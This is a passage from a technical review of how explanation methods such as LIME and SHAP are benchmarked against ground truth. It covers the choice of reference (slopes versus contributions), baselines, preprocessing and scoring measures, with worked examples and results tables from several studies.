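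The third row has the largest gap. In the strong setting, the simulation's formula gives L a slope of 0.5 in one group and −1.5 in the other. A logistic regression without interactions has only one slope for L, so it must get the direction wrong for at least one group. Yet its fidelity gap is just 0.04 points, because LIME can easily approximate a nearly linear model. A user who checked only whether LIME matched the model would see no problem, even though people in one group would get explanations with the wrong direction for L.

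The neural network can be more accurate than this, but LIME describes it less well here. C and L together nearly determine the group label, so the network can infer which slope to use without being given the label. This makes its output sharply curved, and LIME's line fits one group much less well than the other. When the network received the label directly, the gap in fit was 5.92 points.

Results on real data only partly matched the simulation. Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the tests on census records with income as the outcome, and restricted the range of working hours among the men in the training data. With sex included as a feature, the neural network's gap increased from 0.50 to 2.93 points as the range became more complete, the reverse of the simulation. Results for omitted variables and for effects that differ between groups were consistent with the simulation.

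### Whether accurate prediction is enough

Many researchers treat explanations of a model as findings about the world as long as the model predicts well. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% did this. In leading journals the share was 16.1%. One study used SHAP scores from a predictive model as evidence of which smartphone features customers prefer.

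Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, using three levels each for the number of features, the strength of the correlations, the number of squared terms and the number of interactions. For each dataset, they searched for the best predictive model and then scored SHAP and LIME on two questions.

The first is direction, which they tested by changing one feature by a small amount and checking whether the explanation moved the same way as the true outcome. For SHAP, they recomputed the score at the new value and took the difference. In a correctly fitted linear model, this difference always has the right sign, though a single SHAP score may not. For LIME, they multiplied the coefficient by the change. If the true outcome barely moved, the explanation had to barely move too.

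The second question is whether the features come out in the right order of importance over the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues ran the same explainer on the fitted model and on the true rule, and compared the two rankings. Any bias in the explainer, such as SHAP's tendency to credit inactive features, affects both rankings and largely cancels, so the remaining difference comes mostly from fitting. Carmichael and Scheirer measured a different stage of the process, which may be why they found that interactions raised every explainer's error, while Wang and colleagues found that interactions and curves mattered little.

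On average the explanations agreed with the true rule quite well, but agreement varied a lot between datasets. There was a long tail of bad cases, some from models that predicted very accurately. A good average can also hide an important mistake, because the strength score is a rank correlation. With ten features, swapping the top two lowers the score only from 1 to 0.99, but a manager who relied on the top feature would be using the wrong one.

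Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to match the data. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. Among the properties of the data, correlation was the main cause of mismatches because, as with the near-duplicates above, different models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and the set of models within a small margin of the best one is the Rashomon set. Correlation had already caused this kind of mismatch in Chen and colleagues' gene-expression test.

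High model accuracy may not be necessary for recovering the signal features. Wang and colleagues kept the noise and the sample size fixed, so low accuracy in their tests usually meant a poorly fitted model. When the outcome itself is noisy, even a perfect model has low accuracy. At a signal share of 0.1, as in the hardest settings of Liang and colleagues, a model that had learned the exact rule would have an R² of about 0.1, and exact SHAP would still give every noise feature zero. The gap between a model's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy would be a better guide, but the best achievable accuracy is known only in simulations. In one case in the furnace study, slightly noisier training inputs improved the explanations, although noise generally lowered the accuracy.

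All else being equal, more accurate models tend to give better explanations of the data. The furnace experiments show this for slopes, and the linear calculation at the start of this section shows it for SHAP, since more rows and less noise improve both the predictions and the ranking. But accuracy stops being informative when features are near-duplicates, because replacing one feature with another that has a 0.99 correlation with it lowers R² by only 0.002.

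Wang and colleagues therefore propose checking whether other models in the Rashomon set give the same explanations. This agreement was strongly related to how well the explanations matched the true rule, especially for strength. Agreement between the models' predictions was much less strongly related to it. The check only requires training several good models and comparing their scores. Even so, Wang and colleagues recommend using LIME and SHAP to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

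The caution is justified, because comparing good models can only reveal errors on which they differ. Their simulations included every signal feature in the table. When one is missing or badly measured, all the good models use the same substitute for it. In the earlier example with the faulty instrument, any well-fitted linear model gives X2 more than twice the weight of the recorded X1, so the models would agree almost perfectly and all rank the wrong feature first.

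## How the choice of ground truth and score changes the verdict

In the furnace study, an exact SHAP explanation could get the lowest possible score because the measure compared it with slopes. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (2021) points out that explanation methods rest on different notions of ground truth. An experimenter who chooses one of these as the reference may therefore decide which method wins before running the test.

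### Slopes and contributions

A slope is the rate at which the output changes when a feature moves slightly. A contribution is the amount that a feature's present value adds to the output, compared with some other value, called the baseline. The two can rank features in opposite orders. Take the score

s(x) = 0.5 sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx3/2)

where each feature lies between 0 and 1, and explain it at the point (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). Each sine curve is steep near 0 and almost flat near 1. At 0.9, x1 is near the top of its curve, so it adds a lot to the score, but a small further change hardly matters. At 0.2, x2 has added little so far, but its curve is still steep.

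| Reference | x1 | x2 | x3 | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the point | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.14 | x2, x3, x1 |
| Contribution measured from zero | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.09 | x1, x3, x2 |
| Contribution measured from the average | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.01 | x1, x2, x3 |

All three rows describe the same function correctly. Exact marginal SHAP returns the last row if the background data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the middle row if the background is a single data point with every feature set to 0.

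SHAP's attributions also depend on whether it explains a model's score or the yes/no label derived from that score. The score at this point is 0.66. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever the score exceeds 0.6, and SHAP hides a feature by setting it to zero. Hiding x1 lowers the score to 0.17, hiding x2 lowers it to 0.58 and hiding x3 lowers it to 0.57. The label is therefore "yes" only when all three features keep their values, so each gets a Shapley value of ⅓ for the label, even though x1 supplies about three quarters of the score and x2 about an eighth.

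Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates synthetic classifiers whose reasons for each decision are known by design. LIME and SHAP query the synthetic classifier itself, which rules out errors from training a model. For classifiers built from a formula, the ground truth is the formula's slopes at the nearest point where the classification changes. In the example, that point is about (0.84, 0.08, 0.46), and the slopes there are 0.19, 0.39 and 0.15. This gives a fourth ranking of the features, x2, x1, x3.

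### The September 2026 benchmark

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the same formula in the tabular part of their benchmark. They get each reference by changing one part of the input, running the trained model again and recording how much its output drops.

In the tabular test, each of the three features can take 101 values from 0 to 1, and the correct label is "yes" when the score exceeds 0.6. A small neural network learned this rule almost perfectly from about 4 million rows. The reference for a feature is the drop in the network's output when that feature is lowered by one step of 0.01. The grid has only about 1.03 million different rows, so the altered row is always a valid input and was very probably in the training data.

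The similarity below is the overlap measure from the first section, where 1 is perfect. For the divergence, lower is better.

| Method | Similarity | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute slope) | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE (local rules) | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

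Gradient's near-perfect result follows almost directly from the definition of the reference as the effect of a step of 0.01, which is very close to 0.01 times the slope. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME all measured from a baseline of zero in this test, so they were estimating a different quantity from the reference.

The score's formula gives a rough idea of how much this costs them. If the reference is proportional to the slopes of s, an error-free list of contributions from zero would get a similarity of only 0.44 at the point above and about 0.67 on average over all rows. An explanation that ignored the model and gave each feature a third of the credit would average about 0.72. That is better than four of the six methods in the table, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. (These averages are approximate calculations, not published results.)

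The zero baseline causes another problem in the roughly half of rows where the correct answer is "no". Setting a feature to zero can only lower the score further, so a well-trained network outputs nearly 0 for every altered copy of the row. LIME and Kernel SHAP then have almost nothing to divide among the features, and rescaling the attributions to add up to 1 magnifies whatever remains. Sampling error probably contributes little, since three features form only eight coalitions.

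For the other two tests, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes of synthetic birds and removed a whole part at a time, such as the beak or a wing. Gradient no longer led under this reference. On images, its similarity was 0.378, almost the same as the 0.380 of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. LIME had the lowest similarity of the six methods, 0.293, but the highest score on a version of AUROC, 0.932. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME scored groups of neighbouring pixels, which separated the bird from the background but did not divide the credit correctly among the bird's parts.

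Another test converted each bird's outline into a series of up to 1,251 distances from the bird's centre. RISE, which hides random stretches of the series, had the highest similarity to the reference at 0.522, followed by LIME at 0.442 and Kernel SHAP at 0.007. Kernel SHAP treated each distance as a separate feature, while the reference came from removing whole parts of the bird, which changes many distances together. No method scored highest in all three tests, but the tests also used different references.

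### Forty datasets with readable models

Rahnama and colleagues (2023), in *Can local additive explanations explain linear additive models?*, avoided synthetic outcomes and instead chose models simple enough to provide their own reference. They trained linear regressions on 20 datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 others. Each of these models adds up one term per feature, and that term is the reference:

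| Model | Output explained | Reference for feature j |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | the prediction | weight × value |
| Logistic regression | log odds of the class | weight × value |
| Naive Bayes | log odds of the class | log of how much more likely the value is in this class than in the other |

Rahnama and colleagues explained the models with LIME, Kernel SHAP and Local Permutation Importance (LPI), which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. LIME and Kernel SHAP each used 5,000 samples. The main measure was the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the absolute reference values, averaged over the test rows. They expected a good method to reach about 0.7, and certainly no less than 0.5.

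| Model | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

They conclude that LIME and SHAP pass the test for linear regression but are not trustworthy for high-stakes classification. They suggest this may be because classifiers have more complex decision boundaries and because LIME and SHAP explain probabilities with a linear surrogate. Neither reason fits the logistic regressions, because the explainers received the log odds, which are an exactly linear function of the features. Explaining the log odds is mathematically the same task as explaining a linear regression.

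Averaging the published logistic-regression results separately for different kinds of dataset gives a better clue:

| Datasets | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with numerical features only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 14 that also have categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

So nearly all of the failure comes from datasets with categorical features. Rahnama and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the number of these features grew. They coded each category as a column that contains 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. The reference score is weight times value, so it is 0 for every category that doesn't apply, but SHAP compares the row with the average. If a category has a weight of 2 and applies to 40% of rows, a row outside it has a reference score of 0 and a SHAP score of −0.8.

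This mismatch should lower the correlation, but probably not to zero. Three quite different methods failed on the same 14 datasets, so the cause is more likely something they shared, such as the reference or the coding of the columns. The logistic-regression results are therefore weak evidence that LIME and SHAP can't explain classifiers.

### Why raw coefficients are the wrong reference

Carmichael and Scheirer object to using raw coefficients as the ground truth because their units and baseline differ from those of LIME and SHAP. LIME without binning standardises the features, and SHAP measures contributions relative to an average, so neither method's values should match the coefficients of a linear model.

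Suppose the model is f = 3a + b, where a has a standard deviation of 1 and b has a standard deviation of 10. In the row being explained, a is 1 above its average and b is 5 above its average.

| Quantity | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | 3 | 1 |
| LIME coefficient (no bins or ridge penalty) | 3 | 10 |
| Exact SHAP score | 3 | 5 |

If the raw coefficients were the ground truth, both methods would seem to rank the features in the wrong order, although neither had made an error. Carmichael and Scheirer avoided this for their 2,000 formulas by first converting both methods' scores to contributions. For LIME, the conversion includes dividing each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation.

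Rahnama and colleagues multiply each weight by the feature's value, so most of this objection doesn't apply to them. But they don't adjust their reference for SHAP's baseline, so it depends on where each feature's zero is. The usual preprocessing steps move that zero to the feature's average (standardisation), median (robust scaling) or smallest value (min–max scaling).

For example, let f = 2x1 + x2, where both features range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. In the row (0.6, 0.9), weight times value is 1.2 for x1 and 0.9 for x2, so x1 ranks first. After the features are standardised, the same products are 0.2 and 0.4, so x2 ranks first. Standardising changes neither the model's prediction nor its exact SHAP scores, which are 0.2 and 0.4. SHAP's rank correlation with the ground truth would therefore be −1 with raw features and 1 with standardised features.

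Rahnama and colleagues found that preprocessing made almost no difference to how well the models predicted but did change the explanation results. These are the rank correlations for logistic regression:

| Preprocessing | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Robust scaling | 0.192 | 0.298 | 0.176 |
| Min–max scaling | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.067 |

LIME ranks first with standardised data, and SHAP ranks first with the other two. The position of zero can't be the only cause. If it were, SHAP should have done best after standardisation, where its baseline matches the reference, but it did worst there.

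### The same explanations under different measures

The best-scoring method also depends on the measure. On the standardised data, Rahnama and colleagues compared the logistic-regression explanations with the reference in two more ways and ran a deletion test. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
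| Similarity based on Euclidean distance | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| Deletion | 36.51 | 35.79 | 40.66 |

The measures may have used different versions of the scores. For linear regression, LPI had an average cosine similarity of −0.342, which is impossible if all the numbers are absolute values, so the cosine comparison must have kept the signs that the rank correlation removed.

Rahnama and colleagues recommend rank correlation for tabular data. They support this with a small example in which, they say, an explanation with the features in reverse order scores better on cosine similarity and Euclidean distance than one with the correct order. By their own numbers, the correct order scores better on both. Its cosine similarity is 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the reversed order, and its Euclidean distance is smaller.

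Measures can disagree in this way, though. Take the contributions from zero in the sine example, rounded, and add two noise features:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 (noise) | x5 (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A ranks the features correctly and assigns zero to the noise features, but it reports only half of x1's contribution. B's amounts are almost right, but it ranks x2 below both noise features.

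| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal features in the top three | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Overlap | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.09 |

A is better for deciding which columns to keep in a dataset, because relying on B would mean dropping a signal feature and keeping two noise features. But B is better for finding out how much of the score is due to x1.

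Image benchmarks also require a choice of ground truth and score. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews evaluations with a synthetic ground truth, which it calls SAIG methods. One approach joins pictures of several classes into a mosaic and checks whether an explanation assigns importance to the tiles of the predicted class. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that this tests where the importance is assigned but not how much. Another approach pastes an object onto a background scene and compares the explanations of a model that recognises objects with those of a model that recognises scenes. They note that this compares models and doesn't grade a single explanation.

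### What a fair test has to state

Researchers need to state whether they are testing explanations against the data or the model, all the signal features or only the locally active ones, and slopes or contributions. Otherwise, results can seem to conflict when they don't. For example, Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP were more accurate for logistic regression and naive Bayes on datasets with more correlated features, which seems to contradict earlier studies. But they scored the explanations against the model's own terms, so the scores could not fall because the model relied on the wrong one of two similar features.

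If the ground truth is a feature's contribution, the test must also specify the baseline against which that contribution is measured. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) applied 14 evaluation measures to nine explanation methods and found that changing the baseline significantly affected the scores. The same explanation can therefore score differently in two studies that use the same measure but different baselines.

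The explanation and the reference must use the same input units and describe the same output. LIME's coefficients are in standard deviations, so either they must be converted back to the original scale or the reference must be converted to match. The choice of output changes the correct answer. In the sine example, x1 should get three quarters of the credit for the score but only a third for the "yes".

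The score should match the intended use, and the study should say whether the score keeps the signs of the attributions and whether it grades single rows or averages. AUROC and the share of true features in the top k are suitable for finding signal features. Overlap and distance are suitable for measuring how much each feature contributes, but only when the reference amounts have the same baseline and units as the explanation.

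Finally, a score should be compared with its chance level. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC and 0 for rank correlation, and the top k of a random ranking of M features contains on average a share k/M of the true ones. Overlap has no fixed chance level. Giving every feature equal credit scores about 0.72 in the three-feature benchmark, but would score 0.01 with 100 features if one deserved all the credit. An overlap of 0.60 is therefore poor in the first case and very good in the second. Stassin and colleagues measured chance performance directly by including three dummy explanations, such as random importance maps, which exposed limitations in how the measures rank methods.

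A study that specifies all of this can test separately whether a method correctly computes the quantity it is designed to compute and whether that quantity is what the user needs. The published rankings combine these two questions. In the three-feature benchmark, the first test would compare Kernel SHAP with exact Shapley values for the zero baseline, which takes only eight model predictions per row. The second depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who can change x1, x2 or x3 slightly needs the slopes, and at the example point the best feature to change is x2. To explain why the score is 0.66 and not zero, the user needs the contributions, most of which come from x1.
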